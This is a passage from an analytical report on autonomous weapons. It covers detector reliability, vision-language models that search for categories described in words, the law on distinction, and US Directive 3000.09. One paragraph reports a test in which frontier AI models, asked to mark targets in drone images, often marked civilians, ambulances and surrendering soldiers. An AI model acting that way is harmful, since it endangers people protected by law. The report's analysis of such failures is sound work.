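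The reliability of even a simple physical proxy, such as heat, depends on the target's surroundings. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines programs that detect drones by their heat. Heat is a weaker signal when a drone is about as warm as its background. In mountain footage, the programs detected drones more reliably against open sky than against forested slopes, and their performance dropped sharply for targets that took up very few pixels.

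Camouflage is a harder test because an enemy chooses it. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on real vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. Performance fell substantially, even though the test photographs were mostly close-ups in which the vehicles were still clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The researchers then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the detector's result on a standard 0-to-100 detection score by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for netting. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder to imitate, and the gain was 4.4 points even after extra training of the image generator. So engineers can fix much of a weakness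 once they know about it, at least if they can produce realistic examples.

Results can also vary within one war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO tested a classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. It named the type of vehicle correctly in 81 per cent of pictures from the first video, 45 per cent from the second and 88 per cent from the third, a difference they attribute to the quality of the videos. They had not trained the classifier for this task or tried to maximise its accuracy, so better results are surely achievable. But the average of the three scores, about 71 per cent, would badly mislead a commander whose battlefield resembled the second video. They also explain that testing cannot fully establish how a classifier will perform, because the possible images are practically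 unlimited and testers can only try a finite sample and hope that it resembles what comes later.

*SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of programs that detect landmines lying on the surface, found that a program's rank in the laboratory did not predict its rank in the field. The order changed when the researchers moved from familiar conditions to unfamiliar ones, and larger models were not consistently more robust. A military that buys the program that ranks first in a laboratory test may therefore not be buying the best detector for the place where it will fight.

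In the example, suppose unfamiliar terrain raises the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged as tanks from 2 to 6 per cent. If the classifier still finds 90 per cent of the tanks, it will flag 45 tanks and 57 other vehicles, so most of its flags will be wrong.

### When the category is in ordinary words

Older classifiers can identify only the categories that engineers trained them on. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can accept a new category described in ordinary words. A commander could type "lorries carrying ammunition" and the software would search for them, even though nobody had built a profile for that phrase.

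When the commander's own words go straight into the machine, the language model, rather than an engineer, translates them into patterns in sensor data. It uses associations from its training that nobody chose for this purpose and that may be very hard to inspect. When an engineer supplies a minimum speed for the Phalanx phrase "small high speed surface craft", other people can read the number and argue about it, whereas a language model can classify each boat as inside or outside the category without anyone stating a cutoff.

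Tsourveloudis gave five detectors the names of 80 object categories and tested them on 3,592 aerial images. The best detector made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones, and found only a quarter of the objects. The detectors were general programs trained mostly on pictures taken from the ground, so training them on aerial images would probably help a good deal.

His results on wording are likely to matter for longer. When one detector received all 80 names at once, it found 218 objects. When he gave it only the names of things in each picture, one at a time, it found 3,409. The detector could often locate an object but confused one label with another. Some categories overlapped, such as "vehicle" and "small car", and others differed only in a passing state, such as a working chimney and one not in use. Adding synonyms did not help. Putting "aerial view of" before each name made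 the detector report far fewer objects; 93 per cent of its detections were correct, but it found only 2 per cent of the objects. If a weapon worked this way, its effective profile would depend on the exact phrase and on the other phrases on the list, so an officer who reworded a category to make it clearer to colleagues could change what the weapon struck.

Larger models understand language much better, but their results on military images are uneven. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on questions about satellite pictures of military sites. The best model averaged 71 per cent. The best score for inferring a facility's purpose, such as logistics or training, was 67 per cent. This task matters because a building's legal status often depends on its use. With added noise or parts of the image hidden, the best scores were around 80 per cent, and most models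 did much worse. When asked to locate an object from a description in words, the best model succeeded half the time, and many scored close to zero. Some of those low scores may reflect the format of the answers more than poor vision, since the model with the highest overall average scored zero. All of the models are older than today's leading ones, which may well do better.

Higher accuracy would not eliminate profile error, because a model may correctly recognise an ambulance and still count it as a "target". Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that current models, when asked to mark targets in drone images, often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, although the testers did not measure targeting accuracy. A more careful instruction could reduce this, but the commander would have to think of each exception and put it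 into words.

For now, the largest models are impractical for small weapons. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, finds that they need too much memory to fit on drones, are too slow for many tasks in flight, and have not yet been shown to perform reliably in variable conditions. GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Until then, militaries will probably run them on a few large platforms or on remote computers, which an enemy can cut off by jamming the link.

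### The limits that Article 36 proposes

Article 36 suggests that states write rules about profiles themselves, because a profile is where the intention behind a weapon meets the way it works. Its 2019 paper lists options for discussion:

- Ban profiles that represent people in any form. A weaker alternative would allow them only where the military has effectively excluded civilians.
- Ban profiles that rely on age, race, gender or other social identities, including when biased training data has this effect by accident.
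- Ban profiles that change during use, or that the weapon develops for itself.
- Where a profile covers both civilian and military objects, ban the weapon from places where the two are mixed, or require the military to keep civilians out.
- Require users to understand the profile, including the things it will match that are not military objectives.
- Forbid users to assume, in their legal judgements, that the weapon will recognise and avoid civilians.
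- Require users to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, to know how destructive each strike will be, and to make their legal judgement close enough to the attack that it still applies.

The limits on place are the most powerful of these. In the example, if the commander confines the search to one end of the valley, where there are 50 tanks and only 50 other vehicles, the same classifier flags 45 tanks and 1 other vehicle. The share of correct flags rises from 70 to 98 per cent. If 40 of the 50 tanks are lawful targets, the lawful share rises from 56 to 78 per cent. The remaining errors are nearly all profile errors, which the commander can reduce only by learning more about those particular tanks.

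The duty to understand the profile is harder to meet, though it is easy when the profile is a weight of 150 kilograms. Moyes says in the podcast with Minor and colleagues that a weapon with a learned classifier could be extremely reliable at identifying tanks while its users had very little idea what else it would identify as a tank. Under the 2019 paper's proposal, testers should find out what triggers the weapon and explain this in practical terms, which they can do only for the conditions they have tried. Commanders are not expected to know the sensor values.

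Hua would replace the demand for understanding with a standard of whether the weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. She argues that learning systems may one day apply the law better than people do, even if nobody can explain their decisions, and that requiring human approval before each attack could then lead to civilian deaths. She would also allow weapons that go on learning after launch, which Article 36 would ban. Her standard is attractive because it judges weapons by their results, and a commander's understanding does not make a bad weapon better. But predictions have to come from tests, and the results on camouflage, video quality and landmines suggest that tests predict well only when the battlefield resembles the test site. Hua's standard would therefore also favour small, well-surveyed search areas. There, a commander has less need to know everything the classifier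 might mistake for a tank, because somebody has already checked what is in the area.

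## Which lawful targets are hard to describe exactly?

Engineers can write a fairly good target profile for a tank. A profile for a civilian who has joined the fighting is much harder to write, although the law may permit an attack on either. A legal category is hard to turn into a profile when no sensor can measure the fact that makes the target lawful, or when that fact may change between launch and strike.

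### Tanks, warships and radars

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects are military objectives. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts this definition.

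Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature. They are the easiest to encode because sensors can usually measure features that reveal their military function. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that searches for one type of submarine by its sound, shape and direction of travel, and so is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship.

Even for these objects, some profiles fit better than others. Sari compares the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like. The Harpy responds to a hostile radar signal, which is what puts the radar in the target category. The bomb relies on appearance, so its accuracy depends on how often things that look like air-defence launchers really are. Appearance can mislead, since a military ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, and a town may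 keep an old tank as a war memorial. Still, a tank remains a tank throughout a weapon's flight, and a commander who knows the search area can allow for the memorial.

### A bridge and a pickup truck

Most objects in a war zone are civilian and become military objectives only in particular circumstances. A bridge may qualify by use, because enemy lorries are crossing it; by purpose, because the enemy intends to send them across; or by location, because it controls the only way through a valley. If an enemy general decides tonight to use the bridge tomorrow, its legal status may change at once, though it looks the same. This matters little if planners have chosen that bridge after studying the enemy's plans, since they can give the weapon its coordinates. But a weapon searching for "bridges" could not distinguish those the enemy intends to use from the rest.

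A pickup truck is harder to describe exactly because it also moves. Suppose it carries vegetables on Monday, soldiers borrow it on Tuesday to reach the front, and the owner has it back on Wednesday. It is a military objective only on Tuesday, but if the soldiers sit under a tarpaulin, it looks the same on all three days. A target profile that required a mounted machine gun would be far more reliable, but it would miss this truck even on Tuesday.

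The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example, a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian service before the strike. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, as earlier drafts in the CCW talks did. This would rule out the bus and the borrowed pickup as targets, but some borderline cases would remain. Some armed groups have few tanks and fight from pickups with guns bolted to the back. A lawyer could argue that the gun makes such a truck military by nature, or that it is still a civilian truck in military use.

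Governments also disagree about what the definition covers. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) notes that the US Navy's legal handbook extends it to objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, and that this extension is controversial. Two allies could therefore disagree about whether a convoy of oil tankers belongs in the profile even if they agree on every fact about it.

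### Soldiers and members of armed groups

Apart from medical and religious staff, members of a state's regular forces are lawful targets because of their membership, even if they work as cooks. Membership lasts until discharge, and uniforms make it partly visible, so "enemy soldier" is one of the easier categories of people to describe. A camera-based system may still misidentify similar uniforms or classify a hunter in camouflage as a soldier.

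Rebel forces and militias seldom have consistent uniforms or formal enlistment. In its 2009 guidance on who may be attacked, the ICRC proposed defining their members by what they do. Under this definition, a person belongs to an organised armed group if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can qualify before their first attack. People who only recruit, train, finance or make propaganda for the group are civilians, and so are former fighters who have returned to civilian life.

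The ICRC chose function as the test because family ties and loose affiliation are poor evidence that someone fights. This test protects a fighter's brother who lives in the same house, but a person's role shows in what they do over weeks or months, and the sensors on a weapon overhead record only a few minutes of that. Intelligence staff might establish that a particular person has such a role and give the weapon a way to recognise them, but then people have chosen the individual and the weapon only has to find them.

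### Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities

Civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define direct participation, so the 2009 guidance offers three tests, all of which an act must meet. They are usually called threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus, and Schmitt (2012) also uses these names.

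- **Threshold of harm.** According to the ICRC, the act must be likely to damage one side's operations or its capacity to fight, or else to harm people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** The act must cause that harm directly. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains this as harm "in one step", for example as an integral part of a specific, coordinated combat operation.
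- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be linked to the conflict, meaning that its design is to support one side and harm the other.

The tests often separate acts that look identical. Under the guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a gun crew at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives the same load from a factory to a port is not. The nexus test can depend on facts that even a perfect video might not show, such as why a civilian is stealing weapons from a military base. In the ICRC's example, a thief who means to sell the weapons for personal gain is committing an ordinary crime and keeps their protection. If the thief is stealing them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack the thief during the theft.

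The best-known objection to the guidance is that "one step" is too narrow. Under the guidance, a civilian who plants roadside bombs takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who assembles them in a workshop does not. Many military lawyers find this absurd, because the bombs have no other use and the maker may be more important to the campaign than the planter. Defenders of the rule reply that if every necessary contribution counted, workers in munitions factories would become targets as well. That worry is serious, but it might be possible to include the bomb-maker without including the factory workers.

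Another complaint is that civilians can regain protection between attacks. Participation covers preparing for an attack, travelling to it and returning, after which the civilian is protected again. A farmer who attacks a patrol every few nights could therefore pass in and out of protection, which critics call a revolving door. The ICRC answers that someone who fights regularly for an organised group may have a continuous combat function and so lose protection while they have that role. This doesn't cover people who fight often but belong to no group. Critics also object that a cook in a state's army is always a lawful target while a cook for the rebels is a civilian.

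Krebsbach (2017) explains in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* lists considerations to weigh together, including how much the act harms the enemy, how closely it is connected to the fighting and how important it is militarily. The ICRC, by contrast, uses its three tests as a checklist. The manual's approach gives a commander more freedom to reach a sensible answer about the bomb-maker, but it gives an engineer less to work with because it sets no weights. Even if a machine could see everything, somebody would first have to decide which position in these disputes it should apply.

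### Surrender, wounds and doubt

An enemy soldier can stop being a lawful target within a second or two. The law forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The soldier still wears the same uniform and may still have a rifle within reach, so most of the features in the target profile stay the same.

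Surrender also has no standard signal. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising their hands may look much like one preparing to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, thrash about in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. Programming a weapon to spare anyone with raised hands would not protect a soldier with broken arms. The ICRC warns that using many weapons at once that cannot reliably recognise surrender or injury could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law prohibits.

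When attackers are unsure about a person, Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that the person is a civilian. It has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The presumption cannot apply to every trace of uncertainty, or armies could hardly fight at all, and states differ on how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari collects their positions:

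| Source | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt requires more information first |
| France and Spain | The attacker is reasonably certain |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | There is no substantial doubt |
| United States | The attacker believes in good faith that the target is lawful, on more than speculation |

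Under the American standard, being a man of military age does not by itself make someone a target. Sari seems right that looking for one fixed level of certainty is a mistake, because the right level depends on what each attack would achieve and how much harm an error would do.

Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would hesitate. They suggest that engineers could give a weapon numerical values for doubt. The probability that a target was a combatant would fall if it was the size of a child and rise if it was firing a weapon. Commanders could then set the cut-off before launch, accepting more doubt in an area of heavy fighting than in a quiet one.

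Confidence scores would not remove profile error, since a classifier may assign 99 per cent confidence to its identification of a man with a rifle, and that score does not indicate whether he is a fighter.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement, orders that state when they may use force and add their own terms. The American standing rules, issued in 2005, define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts known at the time, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

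These terms describe when soldiers may defend themselves, whereas IHL describes whom they may attack, and the same person can meet one standard but not the other. A commander can also declare an enemy force hostile, after which soldiers may attack its members without waiting for a threat. In the following table, the IHL column applies the ICRC's tests.

| Person | Lawful target under IHL? | Hostile act or intent? |
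|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier asleep in barracks | Yes | No |
| Civilian planting a bomb on a patrol's route | Yes, at that time | Yes |
| Robber shooting at a patrol to steal its cash | No, as the robbery has no link to the conflict | Yes |
| Fundraiser for an armed group | No | No |
| Unconscious enemy soldier | No | No |

The patrol may shoot back at the robber in self-defence, but that does not make robbers a target category for the rest of the war. Someone who approved "persons showing hostile intent" for a search of the whole city would be authorising a hunt under a rule meant for a soldier facing a threat.

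Sensors can often detect a hostile act, such as a muzzle flash or a missile launch. Hostile intent is harder to identify because it requires predicting what somebody will do. Soldiers who are unsure may shout, shine a light or fire a warning shot to see how the person reacts. Identifying an "imminent threat" also requires a judgement about time. There is no agreed number of seconds that makes a threat imminent, so an engineer would have to choose one, as with the Phalanx's "high speed" boats.

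### Must the weapon be able to tell the difference?

The ICRC argues that the status of people, and of objects that are not military by nature, depends on context and values that nobody can fully reduce to a formula. It is concerned partly that machines interpret situations badly, and partly that a target profile is general, so whoever writes it must anticipate every relevant way a person might be protected. In a 2019 note on targeting people, Article 36 adds that nobody can use the legal concepts to determine the right answer in advance, so someone must evaluate the actual circumstances.

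Schmitt and Thurnher think this misunderstands how the law works. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if it cannot distinguish lawful targets in any of its intended uses. Otherwise, its lawfulness depends on where people use it. Even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, because no civilians are there. Humans would still make the value judgements, but earlier, when they set the weapon's limits and when a commander decides that those limits suit the battlefield. The commander's decision generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates.

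They also point out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed that it was climbing.

These cases are good evidence against trusting a person just because they are in the loop. But instruments can reliably identify a helicopter's type and measure an airliner's altitude. Better use of the ship's data would have removed one reason for suspecting the airliner, but it would not have shown what the pilot intended. The cases therefore support giving machines a larger role in measurement, but are much weaker evidence that machines can judge intent.

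### An armed man near a checkpoint

Suppose soldiers guard a checkpoint at the edge of a town where civilians still live. A man in ordinary clothes stands 150 metres away with a rifle, watching the road. An autonomous gun at the checkpoint has the target profile "armed person within 200 metres, not in friendly uniform", and he matches it.

Four men could stand in the same place, hold the same rifle and look in the same direction, but have different legal status. A shopkeeper guarding against looters and a thief waiting for a delivery van are both civilians. A lookout timing the patrols for an attack that night is taking a direct part in hostilities. A man who fights regularly for an armed group is a lawful target even if he is only waiting for a friend.

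Article 36 maintains that a firearm is not enough to make the man a target, even combined with his clothes, gestures, height and location. Schmitt and Thurnher treat a weapon as evidence that raises the probability that he is a fighter. Both can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the town has 1,000 men, 10 of them fighters, and that 80 per cent of the fighters and 4 per cent of the other men carry rifles openly. Then 8 fighters and about 40 other men are openly armed. The rifle raises the chance that this man is a fighter from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, a large increase but still far below Norway's "more likely than not".

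Schmitt and Thurnher's own rule would therefore exclude this gun, because they write that an anti-personnel weapon designed for towns is unlawful in that role if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The two sides disagree instead about a more capable gun. Today's AI models can interpret a scene far better than anything available in 2013, so a machine might be able to read the man's behaviour as well as a tired soldier does. But the scene may not contain the deciding facts. A soldier might call out to the man or ask a local policeman who he is. A machine could do some of this too, if its designers gave it a loudspeaker and a link to someone who knew the town.

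The gun also has an advantage over the soldier, because it has no life to lose by waiting. American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq shot civilians whose cars failed to stop, in part because the soldiers might have died if they had waited another second. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a machine could hold its fire until someone fired at it. The profile would then be "person shooting at the checkpoint", which replaces a guess about intent with an act that sensors can detect. The gun would spare the shopkeeper and the lookout, although the lookout is a lawful target. It could still shoot the shopkeeper by mistake if the shopkeeper fired at looters running past the gun, and its designers would have to make it stop as soon as an attacker gave up.

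Moving the gun to a place where most of the men are fighters would make its target profile more reliable. In an evacuated village where 90 of the 100 remaining men are fighters, more than 99 per cent of armed men would be fighters if the rates of carrying rifles stayed the same. That would satisfy most of the standards on doubt about whether an armed man is a fighter. But a fighter who has just been shot and is lying unconscious across his rifle still matches the original profile, even though the law forbids the gun's users to attack him.

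## When does United States policy say a human has selected the target?

IHL determines whether soldiers may attack the man near the checkpoint. United States policy on autonomy in weapons classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. The class determines whether three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the weapon before engineers develop it and again before troops use it, but it does not determine whether an attack is lawful.

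### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a reissue of a directive from 2012. The exact wording of four of its terms matters here:

- An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after somebody has activated it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", and these must "have been selected by an operator".
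- A specific target group is "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks.
- Target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

The glossary adds that a whole class or type of target, for example every tank of one model, does not count as a specific target group. An operator who picks out ten tanks on a ridge has therefore selected a group, but one who enters the name of a tank model has not, however exact the description is.

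The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select targets, and semi-autonomous if people intend to use it only against targets an operator has selected. A missile that can select its own targets, but that its owners mean to fire only at ships an operator has chosen, seems to fit both definitions. In practice, intention determines which definition applies, because the directive treats a weapon as purely semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work autonomously in any mode.

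The definition of target selection is also unclear. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones already selected, time its shots and home in. So a machine may identify targets, but only an operator may identify them "for engagement". That phrase refers to the human's entire contribution, the decision that this target or group is one to attack. The 2012 text was clearer. According to the arms-control writer Mark Gubrud (2015), it defined selection as a "determination" that forces are to engage the target, which is more obviously a decision.

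The 2023 text also drops "human" from the 2012 text's "human operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Both classes of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of one weapon. The American mission to the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement, cited by Just Security, that the vagueness is deliberate.

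### Which weapons need senior approval?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also agree before fielding.

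These officials must verify several things. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement when they plan an attack and use the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area those people intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. The way it selects and engages targets must account for the risks to "non-targets". Lawyers must have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, officials must also have results from tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon, and proof that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour.

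An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment or intended "target sets" change substantially. Adding pickup trucks to the targets of a weapon approved for use against tanks might well count as a substantial change, but someone would have to make that judgment.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
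3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The restriction to materiel excludes the automated gun at the checkpoint, whose target profile describes people. People can still get hurt, because the small fast boats that Phalanx can engage count as materiel but usually have crews. The third exemption is also looser than the second, since it is not limited to sudden or mass attacks.

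Applied to some familiar cases, the rules give these results:

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at one chosen tank | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx, supervised, defending a crewed ship from missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun at a base, firing at armed people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy-style munition searching a province for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
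| Jammer that disables drones on its own | Autonomous | No |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that only recommends targets | Outside the directive | No |

An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require a written record of why it is exempt. Commanders need approval to use or modify it in ways that fall outside the exemption. But an exempt weapon avoids a decision by three officials senior enough to turn down a programme that one of the armed services badly wants.

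The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last.

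### Does the policy require a human in the loop?

Many people believe that United States policy requires a human to make the decision to kill. Gubrud quotes a *Wired* headline about the original directive, according to which a human "will always decide when a robot kills you". In June 2026 a Pentagon official made a similar claim to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that the department's position in the directive is that a person "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

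The directive does not require a human "in the loop" or use that phrase. Such a requirement would make the senior review pointless, because the weapons that need its approval would already be forbidden. A Congressional Research Service briefing by Kelley Sayler says that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that human judgement over the use of force means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. Basumallik and colleagues quote an example from Sayler in which a person assesses the operational environment and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

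By that standard, a crew that studied a valley and launched a Harpy into it would have exercised human judgement, although nobody chose the radar it hit. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" means that a person authorised the weapon's use. The phrase ordinarily means that a person approves each engagement, and in that sense the statement is false even of Phalanx.

The United States may be stricter in practice than its policy requires. According to Just Security, there are no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has never explicitly denied doing so. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. Through the end of 2029, Congress must receive an annual report on the approval and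 deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but outsiders mostly have to infer the practice from the directive's text.

### A missile that hunts for its ship

Gubrud argued in 2015 that the semi-autonomous class was a way around the review. Under the directive, such a weapon may do everything an autonomous one does except select the target. The operator may select the target before the weapon starts searching, so that, as Gubrud puts it, "it can be sent on a hunting mission". Whether the operator has selected the target then depends on what they have to specify, and the 2012 text did not say whether a name, a type, a location, an allegiance or a behaviour would be enough. If a type was enough, an operator could enter "enemy cruisers", send the missile into a busy strait and count as having selected the target, and the three officials would never need to review the weapon.

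His example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon then due to enter service in 2018. A video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed it steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying its target among nearby ships and planning its final approach, all without human contact. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials from the Pentagon's research agency whether this was an autonomous weapon, but they didn't answer. John Markoff, a *New York Times* reporter, later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

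Two defenders of the policy replied. Paul Scharre was a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz later had the job of updating it as a Pentagon official. In Gubrud's account, they proposed to define semi-autonomous weapons by whether "a human has decided" which targets or specific groups forces are to engage. They wanted to reserve the word "decision" for people, because applying it to machines raises murky questions about intelligence and free will. They also pointed to the Wren, a Nazi-era German torpedo that homed in on the noise of ships' propellers. They argued that if such weapons were autonomous, autonomous weapons had existed for generations and the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing".

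Gubrud was not persuaded. He wrote that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. Machines do make decisions in the engineering sense. As the missile nears an unknown ship, it has to act on an uncertain match, because it would never hit anything if its threshold were complete certainty. As for the torpedo, he thought the debate was about future weapons rather than past ones.

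The 2023 glossary answers his most damaging question, because it rules out selection by type. It does not dispose of the rest of the objection. Suppose a bomber crew could launch the missile with any of three orders:

- Attack the cruiser that a satellite photographed here an hour ago.
- Attack any ship in the flotilla it was sailing with.
- Attack any cruiser of that class in the strait.

The first order names an individual target and the second a specific target group, so the missile is semi-autonomous under either. Under the third, it is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. Its software may do much the same thing under all three orders, comparing what it senses with a stored profile and attacking a good match. At 30 knots, the photographed cruiser could be anywhere within about 55 kilometres of where it was photographed after an hour. If another cruiser of the same class is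 in that area, the missile may be unable to tell which one the crew chose.

Under the directive, missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the sensor will find only the selected targets. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a missile could qualify even if the crew's best efforts gave it only a 60 per cent chance of finding the right cruiser and no other. This is the weakest part of the American policy, and stating a required probability would strengthen it more than further qualifying the term "target group" would.

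Gubrud would abandon the distinction. He quotes Heather Roff, who co-wrote the briefing on meaningful human control, calling it "a distinction without a difference". He defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention, whatever its owners intended. Treaties could then list the existing kinds that remain acceptable, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. He would ban weapons that search for generic classes of target. Where a human must still approve the attack, he would require an encrypted record of the decision and the data it was based on.

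His test is much easier to check, since an inspector only has to ask whether anybody must act after launch. But it puts a missile fired at one tank in plain view into the same class as a munition roaming a province, so the list of exceptions would have to separate them again. Scharre and Horowitz's test captures the moral difference between the two cases, because a person has decided which tank the missile should destroy. Their test works well when the weapon reliably finds the target the person chose, but poorly when the person chose a ship an hour earlier and there are many ships in the area.

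### The tank formation that scatters

In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Noah Tan describes a harder case. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

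Tan thinks the answer is uncertain. Continuing the search would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original group, and if the drones then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible. He wants the Pentagon to specify how cohesive a group must be.

A drone can sense that something is a tank and where it is now, but not whether it was in a particular column half an hour ago. While the tanks were together, their grouping and position identified them as members of the formation. After they scatter, the drones can use only a type and an area to identify them, and the glossary rules out selection by type.

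An invented example shows how fast this happens. Ten tanks can each travel at 30 kilometres an hour, and the surrounding country holds one other tank of the same model for every 50 square kilometres. The swarm searches everywhere the ten could have reached.

| Time since the last sighting | Area the tanks could have reached | Other tanks in it | Share of tanks there that were in the formation |
|---|---|---|---|
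| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 1.6 | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 6.3 | 61% |
| 30 minutes | 707 km² | 14.1 | 41% |

The share is *n* ÷ (*n* + *dπv*²*t*²), where *n* is the number of tanks in the formation, *d* the density of other tanks, *v* the tanks' speed and *t* the time since anyone saw them. Because the search area grows with the square of the time, even a modest delay can leave the drones searching for a type of tank rather than a particular group. The calculation assumes that the tanks could have driven in any direction and that the drones find every tank equally easily. Real terrain would usually confine the tanks to fewer routes, which would shrink the area to search. Searching a smaller zone would also reduce the number of other tanks, but would miss some of the ten.

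The other tanks may be lawful targets, or they may belong to a surrendering unit or to friendly forces using captured vehicles. Nobody has checked, because the staff work covered only the ten tanks.

A defender of the swarm could argue that the commander selected ten tanks, and that a tank remains selected after it drives into a wood. This is convincing if something, such as a reconnaissance drone, tracked each tank and passed its position to the swarm. Without such tracking, the selection still exists in the commander's mind, but the weapons can't act on it.

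Another possible defence is that the commander always intended the swarm to hunt for any tank in the zone. In that case, the order specified a type of target within an area, so the swarm was an autonomous weapon from the start. It should have gone through the senior review unless an earlier approval already covered it.

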